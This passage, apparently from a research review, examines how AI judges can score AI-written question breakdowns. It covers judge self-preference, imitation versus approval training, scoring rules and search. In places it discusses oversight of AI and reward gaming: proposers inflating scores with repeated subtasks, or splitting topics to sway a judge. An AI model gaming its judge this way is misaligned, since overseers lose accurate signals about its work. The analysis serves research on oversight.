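This may be too pessimistic for breakdowns, because the purpose of breaking a question down is that someone can do it without knowing the answer. A doctor may have no idea whether tablets will help and still know what to ask. The experiment didn't measure whether a judge could write a good breakdown, which is the relevant skill here. But the outlook is worse in another way, because the finance questions each had one right answer, so a correct response and a correct reference would always agree, while a hard question has many good breakdowns. A judge whose own list is good may still reject a better one because it looks unfamiliar.

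Even experts may be a poor standard. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions. An experienced doctor takes in a patient's colour and medical history at a glance, without turning them into questions. If she writes a list of questions, it leaves out steps she performs without noticing, and a helper who has only the list can't perform them. Evans and colleagues conclude that part of the research is to work out which kinds of decomposition help most, and then to train experts to produce them. This seems right, but it makes the method less appealing, because training the experts requires a view on what makes one breakdown better than another, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

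### Judges that prefer their own kind of work

An AI judge may also favour text simply because it resembles what the same model would have written. This bias is awkward for a method that scores likeness on purpose. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, measured it using summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those written by the other two models and by people. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders in case the order affected the choice. Reversing it changed GPT-4's choice 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2's 89 per cent of the time.

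GPT-4 in particular preferred its own summaries far more strongly than human raters did. The raters chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and over Llama 2's 63 per cent of the time, so its summaries were somewhat better, but not by enough to explain its preference. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose and fell roughly in step. Swapping the labels naming each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference in the other.

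Work from 2026 complicates this result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels can push a judge's verdict either way, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference in medical evaluation. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), looking at results from an earlier study of "AI-AI bias", finds that the models favoured model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Part of the difficulty is that better models write better text, so a simple comparison of scores can mix bias with real differences in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes. That study never has a judge score its own output, and tests whether judges favour models from the same family.

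If all models favour the same style of proposal, that would be nearly as bad for the doctor as self-preference, because she couldn't fix her AI judge's bias by switching to another company's model.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether switching would be enough. They had 39 models answer each of 8,707 hard multiple-choice exam questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The researchers then used the multiple-choice results to calculate how similar each model was to each judge. They measured similarity as how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

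All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But with the marked model's accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

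Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. If the same holds for omissions, an excellent proposer and an excellent judge may both forget the bleeding. Their lists would then get a perfect score for matching, even though both have the same omission. A judge who thinks differently from the proposer is more likely to catch the omission, but will also wrongly flag more good questions because they are missing from the judge's own list. The doctor is probably better off with a dissimilar judge if she is willing to look into each difference, and with a similar one if she only wants a number.

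We can't be sure how much of this applies to breakdowns. Five short questions show less of the writer's style than a news summary does, so self-recognition may matter less. Goel and colleagues measured shared factual errors, but two models that make the same errors need not leave out the same questions. The models in these experiments are also old by now, though more capable ones aren't necessarily less alike.

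Correcting the bias statistically requires reference answers, so it can't be done for questions that have none. Where they exist, researchers can have an AI judge mark many responses, check a few of its marks against the reference answers, and adjust the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no such adjustment can reduce the number of reference answers needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 reference answers without an AI judge still needs at least 500 with one.

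### Imitation or approval

In training by approval, the judge rates the proposal directly instead of scoring its likeness to their own, and the developers train the proposer to earn higher ratings. This suits judges who can recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had, as the doctor probably could with the question about bleeding, because the proposer then gets credit for it. Evaluating is also generally easier than producing, so a model may learn more from a rating than from a measure of its distance from the judge's own text. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use the human and assistants together as a source of rewards to maximise.

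Christiano and Ought later moved from imitation towards approval. Wei Dai, who discussed the change by email with Christiano, William Saunders and Evan Hubinger, has summarised their reasons. Christiano was concerned about the case where the assisted human becomes much more capable than the model in training. The model then can't copy everything the human does, and its closest copy may not be useful. Suppose the doctor and her assistants split the iron question into twelve subquestions, and the model can handle only five. Its closest copy might be five of her twelve, with a rule for combining the answers that doesn't work without the other seven. Training on her approval would instead push the model towards the best breakdown with five questions, which might include none of hers.

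Dai suggested that the human could simplify their own work, as a teacher does for a child. The human would make the lessons harder until the model stopped learning well, then back off and try another way. He got no reply on this point. Saunders gave more practical reasons. He said approval is easier to study with human participants, partly because it needs different sizes of tree and partly because experts who know the whole tree can take part. He still leaned towards imitation where possible. He also thought approval could be a safe target, though he had not yet written out the full argument.

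Another participant in the online debate wanted to use imitation as much as possible and approval only when necessary, but worried that imitation might never produce better strategies for decomposing questions than people already use. To find better ones, a system would have to search for whatever wins the most approval, which would bring back the risk of gaming the judge. This is a serious difficulty for judging breakdowns by likeness alone, because a perfect imitator won't find the best breakdown if no expert would have written it.

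Approval is also limited by what the judge understands, although the limit is higher. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A supervisor who doesn't know what the phrase means can't rate the plan, and neither can a model that imitates the supervisor. The doctor can approve a question about bleeding only because she already knows that bleeding uses up iron.

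Recent evidence favours training on a judge's approval over imitation, at least for chatbots. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) compares training two small models to reproduce reference answers with training them on the verdicts of an AI judge that could consult those references. The second method scored 20.2 points higher on AlpacaEval and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality. It also beat training with a judge that had no references, by 5.3 and 3.6 points. AI judges score both tests, which gives an advantage to a model that has learned what such judges rate highly, so the true gap may be smaller. The references were also finished answers, so the result is weak evidence on whether a model can learn to ask better questions this way.

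Still, it suggests that the doctor could use her list more modestly, as notes she writes before reading the proposal and consults while rating it. When a question appears only in the proposal, she can consider it and approve it if she has some other way of telling that it belongs there.

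## Checking a breakdown against principles

A doctor can judge an unfamiliar question on its merits without a list of her own, but she needs a set of stated principles and a way to combine several verdicts into one.

Some principles concern a single subquestion, so she can apply them without reading the rest of the proposal. Others concern the whole set. The four-question iron breakdown does well on nearly all of them.

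| Applies to | Principle | What the judge checks | Iron-tablet breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subquestion | Answerable | Someone available could find the answer | Passes: a blood test and published trials would settle most of it |
| One subquestion | Single-focus | It needs one answer, not several | Passes |
| One subquestion | Clear | A helper who sees nothing else would understand it | Passes, if "patients like her" becomes "women of her age with low iron" |
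| One subquestion | Relevant | Some possible answer would change the advice | Passes: one unfavourable answer rules out the tablets |
| Whole set | No repetition | No two questions cover the same ground | Passes |
| Whole set | Correct dependencies | Each question comes after any whose answer it needs | Passes: weighing side effects against the benefit comes last |
| Whole set | Nothing missing | No further question could change the advice | Fails: a question about bleeding could change it |

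A question's relevance depends on the answers to the other questions. If the patient has plenty of iron, the side effects of iron tablets don't matter, because she won't be taking them. The doctor should keep a question if it would make a difference under at least one plausible combination of the other answers.

She can run most of these checks by pointing to words in the proposal, but she can't point to a question that is missing. A breakdown can therefore look careful in every line and still miss the bleeding.

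A program can check dependencies if the proposer writes them down. *HybridFlow* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into at most seven subtasks and runs independent ones at the same time. Each subtask lists the results it needs and the results it produces. The program checks that earlier subtasks supply every needed result, that the dependencies don't form a loop, and that exactly one subtask gives the final answer. It tries to repair a plan that fails, and if that doesn't work, it runs the subtasks one after another. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 76 per cent of plans passed without repair. The system answered 53.5 per cent of questions correctly with those plans, 52.4 per cent with repaired plans and 52.8 per cent with sequential ones. Passing the checks first time made almost no difference to accuracy, though the repairs may explain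 why the faulty plans did nearly as well.

The program also relies on the proposer to declare every dependency. One example plan in the system's instructions tests whether the real numbers form a group under multiplication by checking four conditions: closure, associativity, an identity element and inverses. The plan treats the four checks as independent, but the definition of an inverse refers to the identity element, so the fourth check needs the result of the third. The omission is harmless here because the identity for multiplication is well known to be 1. With a less familiar operation, a helper working on the fourth check alone would not have the identity it needs.

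### Turning checks into a score

A judge comparing many proposals needs a number, and the simplest is the share of checks passed. The iron breakdown passes six out of seven, or 0.86, which seems good even though the plan could leave a bleeding patient untreated.

A rating scale can record degrees of quality, but a judge may give nearly everything the same score. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to test factual claims by asking a series of questions about them. An AI judge then rated how relevant each question was to the claim. It gave almost every question about 0.9, including tangential ones and ones that led to the wrong verdict, so its ratings couldn't separate good questions from bad.

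For the single-focus principle, a checklist was found to be more robust than a rating from 0 to 10. The judge gives a yes or no on five points: whether the text is a question, has one focus, avoids joining several claims, has an answer someone could verify, and names the particular people or things in the claim. The score is the fraction of points passed. Narrow checks like these also make it easier for a person to see where an AI judge went wrong.

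Some principles matter more than others, so many scores use weights. In a weighted average, the judge multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. If completeness counts three times as much as each of the other six principles, the iron breakdown scores 6/9, or 0.67. That is lower than the unweighted 0.86, but still high for a breakdown that fails the most important principle.

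Averaging the scores is a problem because it lets good marks on some principles make up for a fatal failure on another. Multiplying them prevents this. The table shows three breakdowns scored on five principles.

| Scores | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 on all five | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.9 |

Averaging the scores for each principle can rank a breakdown with a fatal gap, scored zero for completeness, above one that is mediocre throughout but covers everything. Multiplying the scores correctly ranks the incomplete breakdown lower, because a single zero makes the product zero.

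Multiplying the scores also has two drawbacks. The product shrinks as the list of principles grows, so a breakdown that scores 0.9 on each of ten principles gets only 0.35. Multiplying also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on seven principles and, on each one, independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a perfect breakdown. About 30 per cent of perfect breakdowns would then score zero. Taking the lowest score solves the first problem but not the second. A sensible compromise is to multiply scores only for principles where failure is fatal, such as completeness, and to average those where a shortfall is minor, such as avoiding repetition.

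### Criteria in working systems

*Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SubQuestRater, an early system for scoring breakdowns of questions about pictures. The researchers had noticed that models could give the right final answer after asking useless subquestions. For example, a model that was asked why some men's vests were orange kept asking about orange vests. SubQuestRater therefore ignores the final answer and scores each subquestion on non-repetition, relevance and groundedness (whether the picture or common knowledge can answer it).

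The judge was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and the test used 200 hand-picked questions. MiniGPT-v2, one of the weaker models, averaged 48 out of 100 for non-repetition, 37 for relevance and 43 for groundedness. GPT-4V got 97, 75 and 85, but it was marking its own work. Human reviewers also marked MiniGPT-v2's subquestions, before and after extra training. Their average scores were within 4 per cent of GPT-4V's, and the correlations between the two sets ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. So even in 2024 an AI judge could apply simple criteria much as people did. But none of the three criteria concerns completeness, so a proposer who asked only one good subquestion could get full marks.

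The criteria also don't cover whether a question needs splitting. Training on well-written subquestions improved MiniGPT-v2's subquestions, but its accuracy at deciding when to split fell from 47 to 43 per cent, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

More recent systems use such criteria as rewards in training. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split a sentence into subclaims. A second model, the verifier, then checks each subclaim against search results or an encyclopedia. Each subclaim works like a yes-or-no subquestion, and a single sentence counts as true only if all its subclaims hold.

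Their training used three equally weighted rewards, two of which need no reference answers. The format reward is for correctly laid-out output. For the checklist reward, an AI judge decides whether each subclaim is a single checkable statement, is relevant, keeps the necessary qualifiers, names what it refers to and adds nothing new. Each subclaim's score is a weighted average of these verdicts, and the breakdown's score is the geometric mean of its subclaims' scores (the nth root of the product of n scores). If three subclaims score 1 and a fourth scores 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.67, while the ordinary average is 0.8. The third reward needs a reference answer because it depends on whether the verifier's results lead to the sentence's known label.

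Magomere and colleagues also trained versions with some of the rewards removed. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. The first column is for data like the training data, and the second is for an unfamiliar dataset.

| Training | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a larger model's breakdowns | 71.6 | 66.4 |
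| The same, plus format and known-label rewards | 71.7 | 66.1 |
| The same, plus format and checklist rewards | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| The same, plus all three rewards | 73.2 | 67.2 |

The third row is the closest to what a judge without reference answers could do. Its score fell 1.7 points on familiar data and rose 1.1 on unfamiliar data, but differences this small could be noise. When the researchers skipped the copying stage and rewarded only format and verdicts that matched the known labels, the score on unfamiliar data fell from 68.6 to 58.9. The model had learned to make fewer, coarser subclaims, which worked with the verifier on the training data but not elsewhere. Criteria can therefore be useful even when the answers are known.

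Three of the researchers also judged the subclaims that four methods produced from 25 responses (429 sentences in total), without being told which method had produced them. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness. All three agreed between 74 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. The new method scored well on every criterion, although annotators who know the methods may be able to guess which one produced a long list.

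DecomposeRL, the system that Roy Dipta and colleagues built, uses seven rewards. It receives a claim and a document containing evidence, asks and answers questions one at a time, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Three of the rewards are principle checks:

- Format: the output has the required layout.
- Diversity: the questions differ in meaning, which a program measures by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.
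- Joint quality: an AI judge scores each question for being answerable and single-focus, and its answer for agreeing with the document. The program multiplies the three scores, then averages the results over all the questions.

A fourth reward compares the number of questions with the number in a breakdown that another model wrote in advance, so it is more a comparison than a principle check. The remaining three use the known verdict. One rewards a correct verdict. For the coverage reward, a judge sees the answers without the document and tries to recover the known verdict from them. If the judge can't recover it, the questions have probably missed something.

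For the necessity reward, one of the seven, the judge gives one verdict using all the answers and another with one answer removed. The program then scores the question whose answer was removed by comparing the two verdicts.

| | Wrong verdict without this answer | Right verdict without this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict with all the answers | Necessary: +1 | Redundant: +½ |
| Wrong verdict with all the answers | Neutral: 0 | Harmful: −1 |

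The whole breakdown gets the score of its worst question, so several necessary questions can't make up for a harmful one. Removing each question in turn tests relevance much more precisely than asking a judge for a rating, but it doesn't show what happens when two questions are removed together. Suppose the doctor asks about blood in the stool and also orders a test for it. Either answer alone would reveal the bleeding, so removing one changes nothing and both look redundant. She might then drop both and miss the bleeding, or drop one and lose a safeguard against a mistaken answer.

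On two unfamiliar test sets, accuracy fell by 4.8 points without the necessity reward, 3.9 without coverage, 3.2 without diversity and 2.0 without joint quality. The rewards that used known verdicts seem to have contributed more than those that only checked principles. Yet a version trained with known verdicts for only 10 per cent of its claims scored 69.7, nearly as high as the 69.8 of the version trained with all of them. For the other claims, the coverage reward used the majority verdict among the model's own attempts, and the necessity reward only recorded whether removing an answer changed the verdict. That works reasonably well when the answer is in a supplied document and most attempts find it. But agreement between attempts would not reveal an omission they all share, as when ten attempts at the iron question all leave out bleeding.

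*SubSearch*, by Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, breaks a question into search-engine queries and scores them without an AI judge. The scores come from a program that measures how similar pieces of text are in meaning. A query counts as answerable if it is similar to the top three documents it retrieves. A set of queries scores well if their average meaning stays close to the original question, and if each query is relevant to that question but unlike the others. For example, a query with a relevance of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.5 to the others scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 on this last criterion.

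The system combines these scores with a reward for matching the known answer exactly. Apart from a small reward for format, the formula is

r = A + β(1 − A)P

where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, P is the average of the principle scores, and β sets how much they count. The principle scores therefore matter only when the answer is wrong, and nobody could apply the formula without a reference answer. The method of combination made a large difference. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a plain weighted sum led to 27 per cent correct answers. The formula above, with β adjusted during training, led to 35 per cent.

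In a separate comparison, the answerability score raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.5 to 35.6 per cent but lowered it from 44.3 to 42.0 per cent on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact. Rewarding good subqueries may encourage a model to split questions it should answer directly.

| System | Criteria that need no known answer | Parts that use known answers |
|---|---|---|
| SubQuestRater | Non-repetition, relevance, groundedness | None |
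| Magomere and colleagues | Format and a five-part checklist for each subclaim | Whether the verifier reaches the known label |
| DecomposeRL | Format, diversity, joint quality; also question count, from another model's breakdown | Verdict, coverage, necessity |
| SubSearch | Format, answerability, closeness to the question, difference between queries | Exact match with the known answer |

Only SubSearch has anything like a completeness check that works without a known answer, and it measures how close the average meaning of the sub-questions is to the wording of the original question. For example, "Would iron tablets help this tired patient?" doesn't mention bleeding, so adding a relevant sub-question about bleeding would probably lower the score.

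### Checking that nothing is missing

Annotators checking whether subclaims cover a sentence can find everything the subclaims should include in the sentence itself. An open question doesn't contain its own answer, so to find what the iron breakdown has left out, the doctor has to look beyond the words of both the question and the proposal. People are not very good at this.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to evaluate diagrams of why a car might fail to start. Each diagram, called a fault tree, grouped possible causes into branches, such as problems with the battery or the fuel. The researchers varied the structure of the trees and reported that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

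Suppose people who see a full tree blame the ignition for 20 per cent of failures and "all other problems" for 10 per cent. If the tree omits the ignition branch, "all other problems" should rise to about 30 per cent. People who don't notice the omission will leave "all other problems" near 10 per cent and divide the rest among the branches they can see.

Later work offered different explanations. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may mentally move a missing cause into one of the remaining branches, such as putting a faulty ignition switch under "starting system". If so, some of the apparent neglect is only relabelling. Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) treats the result as part of a wider pattern in which people judge an event more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. Relabelling would still be a problem for the doctor, because a helper who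 sees only "Does she lack iron?" won't know that bleeding belongs under it.

These findings are a reason to distrust catch-all questions. Adding "Is there any other reason not to give her iron?" makes the iron breakdown technically complete, just as "all other problems" does for a fault tree. But the helper who gets that question is likely to think of too few possible reasons and answer no.

Sometimes there is a better argument for completeness than a long list. The plan for testing whether the real numbers form a group covers everything because the definition of a group has exactly four conditions. A similar argument works for part of the iron question. If the iron in a patient's body has fallen, more must have gone out than came in, so the patient either takes in too little, because of diet or poor absorption, or loses too much. A doctor who splits the deficiency this way has to consider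 losses, most obviously bleeding. The split leaves no gap even if the doctor has never seen such a case, but they still have to know how iron can leave the body. It also explains only the deficiency, because the patient's tiredness can't be divided into intake and loss in the same way.

Safety engineers face this problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a plant or vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. A typical safety case splits "this plant is acceptably safe" into a claim about each hazard, such as "fire is under control" and "pressure is under control". Good practice requires a separate argument that the list of hazards is adequate, because controlling every listed hazard proves little if the list is incomplete. This argument serves the same purpose as Harth's extra item, the statement that the parts imply the whole.

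Engineers usually support that argument by showing how they looked for hazards. They study accidents at similar plants, consult the people who run the equipment and work through systematic prompts. In a hazard and operability study, a team examines each flow in a plant using guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as". The doctor could do the same for iron entering the body. "Less" suggests poor absorption, "more" suggests a patient who already has too much iron, and "reverse" suggests iron leaving the body, as in bleeding. The prompts don't guarantee a full list, but they help people consider possibilities they might miss when working from memory.

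Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Some contradict the conclusion: "She is bleeding, so tablets alone are bad advice." Others weaken the support for it: "The trials behind these answers excluded patients with bowel disease." The engineers have to answer each defeater with evidence, change the design or the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt. A judge of breakdowns could ask for the same record, because a list of defeaters with a reply to each gives the judge more to examine than a claim that nothing is missing.

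Two independent reviewers can roughly estimate how many gaps remain in a breakdown, though nobody can be sure when to stop looking. Software inspectors use a method borrowed from ecologists, who estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one reviewer finds ten possible gaps, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40 per cent. If the second reviewer's eight are also 40 per cent of all gaps, there are about twenty in total. The two reviewers have found fourteen different gaps, so about six remain. The estimate is too low when some gaps are hard for everyone to see, and slow bleeding may well be one of these.

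### How a good score can mislead

A breakdown can pass every check and still fail because the answers don't fit together. Suppose the doctor has ruled out bleeding and asks the four questions. Tablets raise iron levels slightly in people like this patient, and raising iron reduces tiredness, but only when the rise is large. Both answers are yes, so the combining rule recommends the tablets, which won't help. The breakdown is incomplete because it never asks whether the first effect is large enough to produce the second. But no topic is missing from the list, and a judge checking one question at a time would see nothing wrong. The criteria in the table of systems mostly cover the questions or their answers, and rarely whether the combining rule is right. A judge can guard against this by writing out a specific set of answers and checking whether the advice follows from them.

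The criteria can also conflict, because the easiest way to avoid omissions is to include everything. Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore, an older method, matched the best methods on completeness but scored close to zero on uniqueness. It produced about 23 subclaims per input on average, including trivial ones such as "12 February 2025 is a date", while the new method produced about 8.

Single focus can also conflict with completeness. In OpenAI's network example, a hurried proposer forgets to ask how attacks on servers and attacks on routers might interact. A question about that has to mention both, so it may score lower on a checklist with a penalty for questions that combine topics.

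When criteria conflict, the winner can depend on how they are weighted, and without reference answers the judge has no data for setting the weights. Suppose one proposal scores 1 for completeness and 0.4 for non-repetition, while another scores 0.5 and 1. With equal weights the second wins, by 0.75 to 0.70. If completeness counts double, the first wins, by 0.80 to 0.67. The judge can calculate that the first proposal wins whenever completeness has more than about 55 per cent of the total weight. She then only has to decide whether completeness deserves that much, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

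*PCTD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a weight can matter. The researchers trained a model to split a phone user's request into subtasks, each of which retrieves a suitable software tool. One reward measured how much splitting improved the retrieval of tools already known to be right. The other came from a model that compared the breakdown with a human-written one on completeness, accuracy and three other qualities. With no weight on the second reward, 5.2 per cent of the breakdowns' content was repetition and the retrieval score for unfamiliar tools was 78.6. With both rewards, repetition fell to 0.7 per cent and the score rose to 82.7. Too much weight on the second reward could slightly reduce retrieval accuracy. The researchers could look for a good balance because they knew the right tools, whereas the doctor would have to guess the weights.

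The repetition gamed the score, since repeated subtasks can improve the match with a tool without improving the plan. Other criteria have similar loopholes. A proposer can meet a ban on the word "and" by using a vague noun that covers two things, or meet a completeness check by adding a catch-all question. The fault-tree experiments suggest a subtler trick, because people thought a branch was more important when they saw it split into two. A proposer who wants to discourage tablets could therefore split the side effects into separate questions about stomach pain, constipation and nausea, each clear, relevant and answerable. Selecting strongly for high scores makes such tricks more likely.

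### Whether the principles do the real work

In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, AI researcher Richard Ngo says he has become less convinced over time that decomposing complex tasks would help people oversee AI systems better. He argues that people already break things down whenever they evaluate them, so recommending decomposition adds little. The harder task is describing how to decompose, and he doesn't think the field has made much progress on that, with the possible exception of cross-examination, in which one party questions another about its earlier claims.

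Most of the principles for single subquestions are open to this criticism, since hardly anyone would defend an unclear or irrelevant question. They help reject bad questions but give little help in finding good ones. A proposer who follows all four principles is no closer to thinking of bleeding.

Eric Drexler gives the best available reply in a comment on the post, although he is answering its general argument and not the point about decomposition. He says that making AI safe is an engineering task, and that engineers typically solve problems by improving and combining many components. Spaceflight, he points out, needed no single compelling insight, so it would be a mistake to ask which part solves the hard problem. On this view, a list of principles can be useful without containing a deep idea, and it can improve as people add to it. For example, none of the guide words is profound, but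 together they help engineers find hazards they might otherwise miss.

The reply works best where failures are visible. When a rocket explodes, its engineers learn that their checklist was too short, and they may learn from the wreckage what to add. A doctor can't see her failure when a patient feels better for a few months while still bleeding, so she may keep using the same four questions for years. She can learn from cases where someone eventually found the cause, which is how specialists came to include bleeding on their lists. Ngo's criticism is harder to answer for a question unlike any that people have settled before, because there may be no past failures to learn from.

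## Searching for a better breakdown

A doctor with no past failures to learn from can still look for alternatives. She can ask an AI system for fifty more breakdowns of the iron question, rate each one and see whether any is better than the four questions she already has. She may find a better breakdown, perhaps one that includes a question about bleeding. If she doesn't, she has more reason to trust the original.

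The strength of that evidence depends on the range of candidates and on the judge's ability to compare them. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a clearly better breakdown exists. If one does, her search has an 80 per cent chance of generating it, and she then has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a better one exists falls to about 22 per cent. If she had only a 10 per cent chance of recognising it, the chance that one exists would fall only to about 48 per cent.

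More candidates help only if they differ. If each new breakdown has an independent 5 per cent chance of mentioning bleeding, the chance that at least one of the fifty will mention it is about 92 per cent. But a model that doesn't connect low iron with bleeding could write thousands without mentioning it.

### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

In best-of-N sampling, the proposer writes N complete breakdowns, and the judge picks the one with the highest approval score. *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, by Han and Gardent (2025), tests a version with a panel of judges. Four small language models each broke down the same question, and then each model ranked all four breakdowns. A vote combined the rankings by repeatedly eliminating the least popular breakdown and passing its votes to the next choices until one won. The models doing the ranking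 had a few worked examples but no reference breakdown for the question being judged.

Han and Gardent then compared the results with human-written breakdowns from two datasets, Break and MuSiQue. In the table, a higher wording score or a lower structural distance means a closer match.

| Breakdowns from | Break: wording | Break: distance | MuSiQue: wording | MuSiQue: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
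| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.379 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.633 | 0.356 | 0.551 | 0.476 |
| Phi 3.5-mini | 0.582 | 0.468 | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.595 | 0.410 | 0.578 | 0.399 |
| The panel's choices | 0.692 | 0.365 | 0.655 | 0.370 |

The panel beat each individual model except on structure in Break, where Llama and Gemma were slightly ahead. The rankings also matched how useful the breakdowns were. On Break, all four rankers ranked Phi's breakdowns lowest, and these also led to the worst final answers. Training Llama on the winning breakdowns raised its answer score on MuSiQue from 0.574 to 0.634, close to the much larger GPT-4o's 0.638.

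Four weaker models used as rankers picked worse breakdowns than the original panel, and adding them to that panel didn't improve its choices. Wen and colleagues use a related method that critiques and refines breakdowns as well as ranking them.

These questions are easier to judge than the doctor's because their wording shows what the subquestions must be. One example asks when Allied troops landed in the region where the Semitic Phoenicians settled.

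Best-of-N can waste effort on breakdowns that go wrong at the first subquestion. Beam search builds breakdowns one subquestion at a time. For example, at each stage the proposer might extend each of three partial breakdowns with four alternative next subquestions, making twelve candidates, and the judge would score them and keep the best three. However, the judge may drop a good breakdown early because its first subquestion looks unpromising.

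Chu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, applied beam search to questions that require several facts. Their model proposes a subquestion, looks up documents, answers the subquestion and rates its own work before moving on. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the known ones, averaged over three datasets.

| Method | Average F1 |
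|---|---|
| Beam search | 58.2 |
| Keeping only one partial breakdown at each stage | 56.8 |
| No search | 56.2 |
| Trying different documents but only one next subquestion | 50.0 |

Trying different subquestions mattered, and so did the precision of the ratings. When the model could rate its work only as good or bad, search averaged 55.9, no better than the 56.2 it got without search. Rating each step also worked better than rating the whole attempt at the end. Choosing the final answer by the sum of the step ratings gave 58.2, while choosing it by one overall rating gave 56.0, barely more than the 55.8 from a random choice.

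Monte Carlo tree search, a method long used in game-playing programs, can return to an option it had set aside. As *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes it, each round has four steps. The program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, estimates how well that branch will turn out, and updates the averages of the branches leading to it. To choose which branch to follow, it often uses this formula, which gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried:

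average score + C × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

C is typically √2 when scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the program has tried 20 iron breakdowns. Fifteen began with side effects and averaged 0.7, while five began with the cause of the deficiency and averaged 0.5. The formula gives about 1.33 for side effects and 1.59 for the cause, so the program explores the cause next, despite its lower average. In a board game, the program can play to the end and find out who won, but with an open question, each branch ends in another approval score. A longer search therefore can't correct the judge's mistakes.

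Any damage from a bad score is limited to one question. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes the score in this kind of search as a temporary guide, which the system discards after the task without changing the model.

Choosing a method of decomposition first can be cheaper. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model pick one of six approaches, from answering directly to writing a full plan with parallel branches. A model then rated its confidence in the answer, and the system switched approach, up to three times, if the rating was below 0.7. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the system scored 88.6 per cent, compared with 86.0 without the confidence check. Starting with a random approach lowered the score to 87.2 per cent and more than tripled the cost. But the check helps only when the confidence rating is low, and a model that failed to consider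 bleeding might still rate its advice highly.

### Reinforcement learning as search

Reinforcement learning on the judge's approval also searches by trial and error, but it trains the results into the model. After enough rounds, a single attempt may be as good as the best of many early ones, but the model also keeps any bad habits that the judge rewarded.

Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) used this approach in *DecomposeR* to train a planner for long research reports. The planner produces a graph of web searches, intermediate summaries and a final answer. The reward is zero if the graph is invalid and otherwise a weighted sum of three scores: how well the graph covers a list of points that another model wrote in advance, how relevant and varied its searches are, and how well its structure combines evidence. None of these scores depends on the final report. The researchers then kept the planner fixed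 and trained the part of the system that writes the answer.

To check whether the plans themselves had improved, they had the same model, GPT-4.1, carry out plans from different planners. The scores are from three tests of long-form answers.

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on example plans | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Then trained on the quality of the final answer | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
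| Then trained on the quality of the plan | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, with instructions but no extra training | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

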